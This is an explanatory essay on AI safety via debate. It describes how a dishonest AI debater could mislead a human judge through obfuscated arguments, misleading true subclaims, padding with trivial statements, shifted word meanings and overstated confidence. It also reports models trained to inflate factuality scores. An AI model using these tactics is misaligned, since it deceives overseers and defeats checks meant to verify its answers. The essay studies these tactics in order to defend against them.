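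The proposer then splits the challenged subclaim in the same way. Each new subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say. It must also have enough content to support the proposer's answer if it is false and the judge assumes it. After many rounds, the proposer may end up defending something true. If not, it has collected many false claims that it is allowed to assume, which make it easy to defend another false claim.

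A proposer can also spread a numerical error across many subclaims, as Barnes and colleagues showed with a counting problem. Suppose the debaters can count exactly within small intervals and can only estimate the count in large ones, but both happen to know the total for one very large interval. The proposer overstates this total by 8. It estimates the count for each half, then adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to the false total. Each half is then about 4 too high on average. After three rounds of splitting, the average overstatement per interval is 1, and after ten it is less than 0.01.

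Counts are whole numbers, so if the estimates are fairly accurate, all but about eight of the 1,024 small intervals now have exactly the right count. An opponent who guesses in each round has roughly a 1 in 128 chance of ending at an error.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates between people. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters were members of the research team and paid contractors who understood the questions well. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one.

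The judges knew much less physics. The team first recruited them on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and later on Positly, a similar service. Many read carelessly, so Barnes and Christiano added a screening test. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected people who could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. In the early free-text debates, even very able judges who spent about an hour did not reliably reach that accuracy.

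One reason was that dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the team moved to a structured format. In the version Barnes and Christiano describe, both debaters give several subquestions with answers and may offer different answers to each other's subquestions. One disagreement becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge decides the debate on the final round. The format made dodging harder, but it didn't help an honest debater who couldn't say which step was wrong.

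Barnes and colleagues describe an early debate in which Barnes played both sides. The question was which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from the Bernoulli principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) that the pressure would be higher in one of the pipes and its water would go farther. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the flaw. A judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it is simpler. But the team wanted debates to be decided by one small claim, since weighing two large arguments against each other is much harder in a field the judge doesn't know.

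Barnes and Christiano later built complete dishonest trees for three questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a subquestion with an honest answer and a dishonest one, and the dishonest answers below a node should together imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to show that something speeds up. The error could be a dishonest answer that is plainly worse than the honest one, or a place where the lower answers don't imply the one above. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without reading every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it. A commenter on the tree about the ball noticed that someone who knew only that the overall claim was false would give the same probabilities as the honest debater.

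The honest trees were no tidier, so a judge who distrusted the dishonest trees for being long and complicated would have had to distrust these too. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded, and its debaters' largest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96%, a fine distinction for a judge to make. Another had more than 20 nodes with only one branch finished. The honest debater would probably have lost that debate if the judge had ruled on one particular node, because the debater had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support it.

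As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They suspected that fairly general dishonest strategies made this possible. Dishonest debaters also used this tactic in free-text debates, where they have so many other ways to cause confusion that it is less clear how much this one adds.

The evidence for this is thin. Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how often obfuscated arguments won or how long a second expert took to find the error. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried, the reply was "Not systematically," with the caveat that people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI models turn out to be. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the strategy works. They had written some of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that somebody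 who practised could become good at it. She was pessimistic herself but didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, which they take to suggest that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The pipe debate fits this description, but the three large trees fit it less well because the researchers built them to illustrate the problem. Together, the two examples make it plausible that a capable debater can hide an error from an equally capable opponent, but they don't show how often a model trained to win debates would do it.

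### Can the judge tell that an argument is obfuscated?

A judge could learn to reject an argument that answers a question about primes by listing intervals that nobody can search, because the proposer is plainly avoiding the easy method. The physics arguments are harder to reject on sight. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice something odd, such as a complicated argument about forces where an argument about energy would usually be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Debate is supposed to help with questions in fields that the judge doesn't know, where the judge is least able to recognize a suspicious argument.

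Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might identify obfuscated arguments. One candidate is a mismatch between the argument and how the debater reached its belief, but honest debaters' arguments often have this too. An honest debater may have used a shortcut that it can't justify to the judge, so it has to give a longer argument than the one it relied on. Difficulty in finding an error isn't a sign of dishonesty either, since mathematicians have accepted some incorrect proofs for years.

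If the opponent can see that a split is suspicious and the judge can't, the opponent could try to make that the subject of the debate. A commenter suggested this to Barnes and Christiano and was told in reply that it was the obvious next step. But the opponent's suspicion is hard to justify to the judge. A physicist who has worked through hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will turn messy and another will stay clean, but this feeling doesn't break down into steps that a layperson can check. And if the opponent's argument for its suspicion is long, the proposer can dispute it in the same way, by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

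### Why not write out the whole argument?

A third reply is to make both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts, in language the judge can understand. Each debater reads the other's text and looks for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If the opponent says a passage has no support, the proposer has to point to the sentences that support it. This prevents the proposer from inventing a new split each time the opponent makes a choice.

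If an argument has 1,024 steps, the debaters can write down all of them, and a checker can go through them one by one. A commenter proposed this under Barnes and Christiano's post, and the person who replied agreed that it works and expected people to run debates in much the same way in practice. Barnes and Christiano suggest using a model trained to imitate a human judge as the checker. But then much of the elaborate debate procedure is unnecessary.

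However, the method handles only arguments short enough to write out. A debate can follow one path through a tree of width 2 and depth 40 in 40 rounds, but writing out the whole tree takes more than a trillion steps. For the pull request discussed earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism beforehand.

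Barnes and Christiano state the limit in terms of the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur). Merlin can compute anything but may lie. He sends Arthur a written proof, which Arthur checks in polynomial time and may toss coins to choose parts of it at random. A question is in MA if Merlin can convince Arthur with high probability when the answer is yes, and can fool him only with low probability when the answer is no. The proof must be of polynomial length because Arthur has no time to read a longer one.

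A debater that runs in polynomial time can't write a longer proof either. So Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. Researchers believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues reached by assuming unlimited computing power.

Debate can still be useful, because the arguments it can verify may be far too long for a person to understand without help. Barnes and Christiano think these arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training, though. Larger arguments can also be safe if they are robust, meaning that they stay correct unless many steps are wrong. A robust argument that fails must contain many errors, so a random search has a good chance of finding one. Later protocols, including prover-estimator debate, build on this idea.

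Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments as small or as robust as this. Experts can often be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their concepts shorten the reasoning, but they trust those concepts largely because of experience.

Barnes gave Filan an example of the same problem in a trained model. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked well throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could claim that it had one success rate on the first half of the training data and another on the second, and invite the opponent to challenge either figure. But neither debater remembers how the rule did on each half, so neither can tell which figure is wrong. An honest debater with a good rule would then have to defend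 it with subclaims it can't check, much like those a dishonest debater would choose on purpose.

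## How can a split mislead a judge when each subclaim looks acceptable?

An obfuscated argument contains a false subclaim that neither debater can find. But a proposer can also mislead the judge when the opponent knows exactly what is wrong. The proposer can choose true subclaims that together suggest a false conclusion, or place a few false subclaims among obviously true ones. It can also list possibilities in a way that changes how likely they seem, or use a word that means one thing in the split and another when the judge examines it. The opponent could explain the problem to the judge, but the rules of the debate may give it no good opportunity to do so.

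### True parts, false whole

Suppose a proposer supports the claim that a drug is safe for patients over 65 with three subclaims: the trials enrolled 12,000 patients, the trials were well run, and no patient over 65 in the trials suffered serious harm. All three can be true even if only 40 of the patients were over 65. A drug that seriously harmed 20 in every 1,000 older patients, twice the limit set earlier for "safe", would still have a 45% chance of harming none of those 40. An opponent who has to attack one of the three subclaims will lose, because the judge will check it and find it true.

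*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests whether automatic checkers notice this kind of deception. Its test set, MontageLie, is named after film montage, which rearranges real scenes to give them a new meaning. In the paper's example, Mike was violent towards Amy, they broke up, and she then went out with John. A text that puts the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence, although every event in the text happened.

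Zheng and colleagues started with 1,303 summaries of literary texts and television episodes. The language model GPT-4o mini broke each summary into events in chronological order. A program shuffled the events, and the model then wrote a new summary by adding them one at a time, presenting each as the next thing to happen. The researchers made four false versions of each original. The easiest to detect reversed the order of 80–90% of all pairs of events, and the hardest reversed 5–15%. Two annotators read 200 of the false summaries. At every level of difficulty, they found the events themselves unchanged in at least 98% of cases and the overall meaning changed in at least 96%.

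The checkers could read the full source text, and they scored each summary on how well it matched. The percentages here are AUC-ROC, roughly the chance that a checker scores a true summary above a false one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The best existing checker, GPT-4o mini reading each summary whole, averaged 64.23%. The same model got 50.45% when it used FactScore, a popular version of the split-and-check method from automatic fact-checking. Methods that check whole sentences did slightly better than FactScore, at 51.62% to 56.63%.

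Once the summaries were split, the model missed almost everything it had noticed when reading them whole. Stronger models would probably do better on whole summaries, since the models tested were modest even for 2025. They would gain much less with FactScore, because it discards the order of events before the checking starts.

Zheng and colleagues propose a checker, DoveScore, that restores the order. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one, and then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source. If α is the share of statements that describe events, the score is

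α × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct).

The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, reversing 85% of the event pairs lowers its score from 1 to 0.32. Swapping two neighbouring events changes only one of the 28 pairs and lowers the score to 0.97, but a single swap can be enough to shift the blame from Mike to Amy. DoveScore averaged 65.25%, much better than FactScore but only one point above the same model given whole summaries. On the hardest summaries, DoveScore got 57.87%, while GPT-4o mini got 58.57% when given them whole. DoveScore checks only for false statements and errors of order, so it would miss the 40 patients in the drug example.

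Barnes and Christiano found the same problem in debates between people and added a more general remedy, *meta-debate*. Each round includes one extra question: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? If the proposer's subclaims are true but misleading, the opponent can choose to debate this question and explain why they mislead.

Meta-debate can repair an invalid split. The three subclaims about the drug trials do not establish that the drug is safe, so "all must hold" gives the wrong answer. Once the meta-question is added to the list, the proposer must also defend the false answer that these facts favour "safe". This repair works for any misleading set of true subclaims, but the meta-question may be as hard for the judge as the original claim.

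Meta-debate can shrink the dispute or merely move it, depending on what the opponent can add. In the drug example, the opponent can point out that only 40 patients were over 65. The judge can look up this number and needs only basic statistics to see why it matters, so the dispute is much smaller. In the story about Amy, the opponent can point to the date of the violence.

But suppose the proposer lists true facts about how ageing kidneys clear the drug, and the opponent, which has learned from many similar drugs, expects a kind of harm that those facts don't cover. The meta-question is then whether the facts about kidneys are enough to show that the drug is safe. To answer it, the judge has to know what else could go wrong, which is most of the original question. The debaters can split the meta-question too, but the new split needs its own meta-question. If they never find a missing fact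 that the judge can check, the judge ends up deciding directly whether some list of facts supports a conclusion.

In a related objection, a commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post argued that people with opposed worldviews will never agree on whether each step of an argument is valid, because each side holds a set of beliefs that protect one another. This is a fair worry about meta-questions, since a judge has to rely on background beliefs to decide what a set of facts supports, but it goes too far for questions such as how many patients were over 65.

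Meta-debate also doesn't help against a well-built obfuscated argument. The subclaims of such an argument do imply its conclusion, so the proposer answers the meta-question correctly. Barnes and Christiano present meta-debate as a fix for misleading implications, but they don't report how often judges were right with and without it.

### Padding the list

A split can also mislead by including too many trivial subclaims. A text's factuality score is the share of its statements that a source supports, so a writer can raise it without correcting any errors. If 10 of a biography's 20 statements are false, its score is 50%. Adding 30 statements such as "she was a person" raises the score to 80%.

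Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a language model can learn to do this. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and the older, much weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and trained separate versions to repeat easy facts in different words. They compared the FactScore results with those for ordinary Mistral biographies. Their filter, Core, removes trivial and repeated statements before checking.

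| Biographies | FactScore | FactScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.35% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies when it stated the obvious. It gained less from repetition, probably because a model has to know a few true facts about a person before it can repeat them. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported facts in a set of biographies false, then added padding. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

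To choose which statements to keep, Core first gives each one a weight of −log P, where P is the probability of the statement given only facts that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A statement with P = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with P = 0.001 gets 6.9. Core then selects the set with the greatest total weight in which no statement follows from another, which removes paraphrases because they follow from each other. It also drops statements that follow from these general facts, and it requires a chosen share of the selected statements to follow from the original text.

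The weights also stop a writer from earning credit by asserting every possibility. Suppose a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails. A checker that splits this into "heads" and "tails" finds one of them true and gives half credit. Core keeps the combined statement because it is so improbable, and the text scores zero.

How much padding helps a debater depends on the combining rule. Under "most must hold", a drug with nine trials, five of them unsound, fails by five subclaims to four, but passes by six to five if the proposer adds two trivial truths. Under "all must hold", padding can't make a false subclaim true, but it can make one harder to find by random checking. If one of five organ limits is false and the proposer adds 45 trivial subclaims, the chance of finding it with one random pick falls from one in five to one in 50. An opponent who already knows which limit is false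 can ignore the padding.

A filter like Core would remove the crudest padding from a debate, but a clever proposer could get around it. Core measures how surprising a statement is, not how much it matters. The exact shade of a tablet's coating, for example, is hard to guess but has no bearing on whether the drug is safe. Jiang and colleagues allow for an extra relevance check by a language model, so in a debate somebody would again have to judge what bears on the claim. Core can also miss double counting. Two articles may report the same trial with different details, so that neither statement follows from the other. A majority rule would then count the same evidence twice.

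The filter also lowers honest writers' scores. On medical questions, with a checker that searches the web, Core reduced the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues say Core isn't guaranteed to stop every way of inflating a score and depends on the models that judge whether one statement follows from another.

### Listing the ways something could happen

A judge often has to estimate how likely something is, and the way a debater lists the possibilities can change that estimate. Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge such a tree for a car that won't start. The main branches included the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system and vandalism, and a last one for "all other problems". People estimated how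 many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

Some people saw a version of the tree with three main branches missing. They should have assigned all the failures from those branches to "all other problems", but they assigned too few. Both students and experienced mechanics made this mistake. Splitting one branch into two made the cause it represented seem more important, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

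This matters for any split that ends with a category for everything else. In the organ split, the proposer allowed 1 serious harm per 1,000 patients for the parts of the body it didn't name. If the proposer leaves the kidneys off the list, a judge may not notice how much that last category now has to cover. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports experiments in which people who knew more about a subject adjusted better for missing branches, though still not fully. Judges in a debate will often know less about the subject than the debaters.

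In *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: people may fail to think of causes the tree doesn't show, find the branches ambiguous, or trust the tree because it seems credible. If trust contributes, a judge who remembers that the proposer wants to win should be harder to mislead.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of why descriptions affect judgments. On their theory, people assign probability to a description of an event and not to the event itself. The judged probability that H is true rather than its alternative A is

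P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s(H) is how much support the description of H brings to mind. Listing the parts of H, which psychologists call *unpacking* it, can remind people of cases they would have missed and so increase s(H). Suppose "the drug harms older patients" has a support of 2 and "the drug is safe" has a support of 8. The judged probability of harm is 2/10, or 20%. If naming the heart, the liver and the kidneys raises the support for harm to 3, the probability becomes 3/11, or 27%, although nobody has given any new evidence. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. So the proposer could list the many ways in which the drug might be safe, and the opponent could list the many ways in which it might cause harm.

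Later experiments often failed to find this effect, and some found the reverse. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students to judge how likely various events were. One question described a cheerful eight-year-old, Sarah, who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. Other students read "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". All three versions describe the same event. Across the questions, the average probability students gave was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an unusual one such as horses.

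Hadjichristidis and colleagues argue that people already think of typical cases when they read a general description, so naming one adds nothing, while naming an unusual case makes them judge something they find unlikely. The unusual case has to be part of the question to have this effect, since students who had only studied the word "horses" beforehand gave an average of 55.0%. The analysis covered only seven questions, and some results were weaker when Hadjichristidis and colleagues treated the questions, rather than the students, as the sample. But Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that naming typical examples did not change people's judgments and naming unusual ones lowered them.

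The original effect was less reliable than its fame suggests. As Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out, Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted it three times in a 1997 paper and observed it twice. In one of those two cases, people judged a trial more likely to end without a guilty verdict when the description mentioned a hung jury, which they may not have thought of otherwise.

Other work supports the reversal. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) describes conditions in which people's probabilities for two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, sum to less than 1. Under support theory, they should sum to exactly 1. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which listing details often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily think of those details anyway. Redden and Frederick argue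 that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

A debater could use the effect to help its own side, by naming real possibilities that the judge had forgotten, or to hurt the other side, by describing it through strange examples such as "the drug could harm patients who are allergic to the dye in the coating, or in some other way". A judge can't correct for this with a fixed rule, such as lowering every estimate based on a long list, because some lists raise estimates and others lower them. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities may help, since Tversky and Koehler found that this reduces the inflation. But people in the fault-tree study gave counts out of 100 and still neglected the missing branches, though unlike a debate judge, they had no opponent to name them.

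### Multiplying uncertain steps

When every step of an argument must hold, listing the steps can make a conclusion look weaker than it is. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An honest proposer that states its doubts about each step could lose to an opponent that multiplies the resulting probabilities.

The steps of a real argument are rarely independent. Suppose all ten steps come from one study. The study has a 92% chance of being reliable, and if it is, each step has a 97.8% chance of being true. If it isn't, all ten are false. Each step is still about 90% likely, but the chance that all of them are true is 0.92 × 0.978¹⁰, or about 74%. If the steps were always either all true or all false, that chance would be 90%.

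Dependence can also work against the proposer. If exactly one of ten steps must be false, each can still be 90% likely, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. An obfuscated argument is like this. In the example of a number that both debaters know isn't prime, the proposer lists ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. If the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of them, an opponent who judges each interval separately has to say it is 90% likely to contain no factor. Multiplying these answers gives a 35% chance that the number is prime, even though the opponent is certain it isn't.

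Barnes and Christiano deal with this by *conditioning*. When a debater asks several questions, both debaters must answer each one assuming that the asker's earlier answers are correct. In their example, an opponent thinks that either A or B is false but doesn't know which. It gives A a 50% chance of being true, and B a 0% chance if A is true. The product is zero, which is the chance the opponent gives to A and B both being true.

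With the ten intervals, the opponent says 9/10 for the first. If the first contains no factor, nine intervals remain, so it says 8/9 for the second, then 7/8 for the third, down to 1/2 for the ninth and 0 for the tenth. The product is again zero. Conditioning also helps an honest proposer whose steps all rest on one study. Once the judge accepts the first step, the study is probably reliable, so the later steps become much more likely and the total doesn't fall to 35%.

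Conditioning lets the opponent state its belief, but it doesn't locate the error. The debaters disagree most about the tenth interval, so the debate would naturally go there. But there is a 90% chance that the factor is in another interval, in which case the judge finds no factor in the tenth and the proposer appears to have been right.

Long arguments also require judges to make very fine distinctions. If an argument has 100 independent steps, 98% confidence in each gives a 13% chance that all are true, while 99.99% confidence in each gives a 99% chance. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

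A dishonest debater gains by overstating its confidence if the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the correct answer. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a *proper scoring rule*, under which a debater gets its best average score by stating its real belief.

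One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. When the claim is true, the honest debater scores about 0.02 lower than the dishonest one. When the claim is false, the honest debater scores about 5.3 higher, because it gave that outcome 2% and the dishonest debater gave it only 0.01%. On average, the honest debater scores about 0.09 higher. This advantage comes entirely from the 2% of cases in which the claim is false, so if the judge can't recognise those cases, a debater can still score higher by exaggerating.

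### Words that change their meaning

A debater can also keep an argument alive by changing what its words mean. Suppose a proposer splits "the drug is safe" into two subclaims:

- The drug seriously harms at most 10 in 1,000 patients over 65.
- A drug that seriously harms at most 10 in 1,000 patients over 65 is safe.

If "serious harm" means only death or permanent injury, the first subclaim is true, but the second is false because the drug could still send hundreds of people to hospital. If the term includes a stay in hospital, the second is true and the first is false. No single meaning makes both true, but the debate examines only one subclaim, so the proposer can wait for the opponent to pick one and then choose the meaning that makes it true.

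Barnes and Christiano propose *cross-examination* to prevent this. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant and quote its answers to the judge. The copy doesn't know which subclaim the debate went on to examine.

Here the opponent would ask the copy whether serious harm includes a hospital stay. If the copy reliably says yes, the opponent can attack the first subclaim; if it reliably says no, the opponent can attack the second. If its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The proposer has to settle the meaning in advance or risk being caught changing it.

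Barnes and Christiano say cross-examination also extends the 2018 result of Irving and colleagues from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. Nobody could write out such a proof, but an opponent can question a copy of the debater about one part of it, and the copy can't adjust its answer to fit what the debater is now saying about another part. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

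Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano tried to imitate copying. In one method, debaters explain in advance how they would answer questions about their terms. If an answer still surprises the opponent, the debate goes back to where the term first appeared, and the opponent may change its earlier answers and choices. This needs some good faith, since a debater who keeps causing surprises could send the debate back repeatedly. In the other method, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers for the debater. This gives debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes about what they meant.

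The question can also be ambiguous. In the physics experiments, Barnes and Christiano let debaters ask a *question-definer* what the wording meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer. They also had judges choose the better of two answers to a question instead of deciding whether a statement was true, since a statement like "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false when France has no king.

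Cross-examination works only if the opponent notices the ambiguity and asks about it. Both debaters might know that a term has a technical meaning while the judge reads it in the ordinary way, and then the copy's answers would be consistent. The judge must also recognise a contradiction, but a proposer can claim that two quotations are compatible, and the debaters then have to argue about that. Some useful words have no sharp boundary, so an honest debater's copy may also give answers that seem to conflict, especially if the opponent asks about many borderline cases.

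Questions about meaning also can't expose an error that the proposer can't find. In the factoring example, the copy can answer every question consistently because it can't determine which interval contains the factor and so has no information to conceal.

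## What changes if the judge chooses the split?

If the judge chooses the split, no debater can design it to hide an error or to mislead. But the judge usually knows less about the subject than either debater and may not know which subquestions matter. This disadvantage is greater when finding a good split is much harder than checking one that somebody else has found.

### Finding a split and checking one

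Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in an exchange with Abram Demski under Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. *Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem by breaking it into small, mostly independent ones. Shah describes two versions of the hypothesis that any question can be answered this way.

In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a decomposition tree that a person can check. The person can confirm each leaf and each higher answer given the answers below it, and never accepts a wrong answer when the answers below it are right. In the strong version, the person can also produce the tree, by answering each question directly or by splitting it and combining the subanswers correctly. Debate needs only the weak version, as long as the debaters can find the tree.

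For example, a debater can split the claim that there are infinitely many primes into two subclaims: every finite list of primes leaves out some prime, and if so, there are infinitely many. To defend the first, the debater tells the judge to multiply the listed primes and add 1. Dividing the result by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1, so none of its prime factors is on the list. For 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A judge with school mathematics can check this. But if the same judge had to choose the subquestions, they might ask whether there is a prime above a million, then one above a billion, and never prove the claim.

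Iterated amplification, the scheme that Irving and colleagues compared with debate, needs the strong version because a person does the splitting. Ought, a research organisation that tested such methods on people, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment on its *Factored Cognition* project page. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy can in turn use 100 helpers, 10,101 people put in about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

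If every helper has helpers of their own, without end, the result is *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Amplification is meant to approximate HCH by training a model to imitate a person who has help from the previous version of the model. Ideally, each round of training adds another level to the tree of helpers. In HCH, people like the judge pick the subquestions at every level, so it is the extreme case of letting the judge choose the split.

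Shah notes that the weak version might imply the strong one, because a person could in principle search through all possible trees. Whether this is realistic depends on how much computation is available. Suppose a claim has 10,000 possible splits and only one leads to subclaims that the judge can check. A debater who knows that split offers it. A person with time to try 100 splits at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right split at three such levels in a row.

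### What an idealised debate requires

Shah also pointed Demski to a formal model of debate that gives the exact condition for honest play to succeed. The proposer answers the question and explains the answer with a list of statements, including the statement that the others together imply the answer. The opponent picks any statement on the list. The proposer then either explains that statement in the same way or ends the debate, which it must do after a finite number of steps. When the debate ends, the judge tries to verify the last statement the opponent picked. The proposer wins only if the judge becomes very confident that the statement is true, and 80% confidence is not enough.

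The implication is itself on the list, so the opponent can attack a set of statements that are true but misleading. The meta-question that Barnes and Christiano add to each round allows a similar attack.

Let d(*s*) be the difficulty of verifying a statement *s*, scaled so that the judge succeeds whenever d(*s*) is at most 1. The opponent will choose the hardest leaf in the proposer's tree, so an honest proposer chooses the tree T whose hardest leaf is as easy as possible. It can always win if

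min_T max_{s in T} d(*s*) ≤ 1,

where *s* ranges over the leaves of T. In other words, the correct answer must have at least one tree in which the judge can verify every leaf. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that the proposer can't do better by changing its strategy, because it already wins every time.

The model assumes debaters of unlimited ability, so the condition doesn't cover how anybody finds the tree. A weaker proposer may miss the one good explanation and lose with a correct answer. The condition also doesn't guarantee that lying fails. That requires every explanation of a false answer to contain a false statement that the opponent can identify, and a judge who never verifies a falsehood. Obfuscated arguments don't meet the first requirement, because the opponent can't identify a false statement in them.

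### Could debate work without a tree?

Demski thinks debate may be useful even if many correct answers have no checkable tree. He assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation that shows a person what is wrong with it. A bad defeater has a defeater too, and so on. The debaters then need to find defeaters, but nobody has to split a claim into parts.

In Demski's version, the judge assesses each statement as it comes. A debater gains 1 point for a statement that seems to defeat the previous one, and the other debater loses 2. A debater loses no points for conceding. In his example, a person finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues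 are too health-conscious to eat donuts. The second concedes, and each finishes with −1 point.

The penalty is larger than the reward so that a losing debater will concede instead of inventing another objection. Suppose a debater gives a false but convincing rebuttal, and *p* is the chance that the debate ends before the opponent exposes it. With a penalty of 2, the debater can expect 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points, which is worse than conceding if *p* is below one half. With a penalty of 1, it can expect *p* points, so lying is better than conceding however small *p* is.

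Shah objected that the larger penalty can also stop an honest debater from objecting. If the first debater lies, the second may know a real defeater but expect the first to answer it with another convincing lie. When the chance of that is above one half, the second debater does better by conceding, and the original lie stands, which Demski called "really bad".

Shah argued more generally that something must separate good arguments from bad ones. If every honest argument also has a convincing but dishonest defeater, nothing in the game distinguishes an honest debater from a dishonest one, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski replied that convincing lies might exist for everything but be harder to find than honest defeaters, so training could still favour honesty. He acknowledged that it would be hard to become confident of this.

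They also disagreed about whether Demski had avoided factored cognition. Shah turned a chain of defeaters into a tree. Under an answer A, he put two claims. The first is that B is the best defeater of A, and the second is that B ultimately fails because C defeats it. He then continued the tree with C. If the judge can trust the debaters to have found the best defeater each time, such a tree seems to exist for every correct answer, which is close to the weak version.

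Demski answered with a question about what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish, then "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument for it exists, however long, because the evidence is gone. The assumption that bad arguments have defeaters therefore doesn't imply that true answers have good arguments. Shah said the honest answer would be that nobody can tell, and later explained that he had been counting an answer as honest if arguments could justify it without leaving a defeater.

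By the end, Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions don't seem to imply weak factored cognition, and Demski conceded that his scoring rule helps only under odd assumptions, which would make debate look hopeless anyway. That leaves Demski's claim that debate could protect a judge from manipulation if people can always explain what is wrong with a bad argument.

Demski's proposal is useful to someone choosing a debate's rules because the opponent doesn't have to work within the proposer's split. In the factoring example, the opponent could ignore the ten intervals and use the Miller–Rabin test as a defeater. But as a commenter pointed out to Demski, the judge also has to see that the defeater applies to the argument. In the pipe debate, Barnes had a defeater in the impossibility of perpetual motion, but a judge would have had to weigh it against a long argument about pressure.

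### What the judge gains and loses by choosing

A judge who chooses the subquestions for the drug claim can ask early how many patients over 65 took part in the trials. The proposer can't leave that question out, pad the list with trivial truths or choose the field in which the judge is weakest. It also can't prepare a split that hides one false leaf where nobody can find it.

However, the model still supplies the answers, and each answer affects what the judge asks next. An alarming detail about the liver may keep a layperson asking about the liver while the danger is in the kidneys. The judge can also omit something important through ignorance. A judge who has never heard of drug interactions may not ask how a drug interacts with a common blood thinner, and the resulting split is just as invalid as one from a proposer who left out the interaction, perhaps to hide it.

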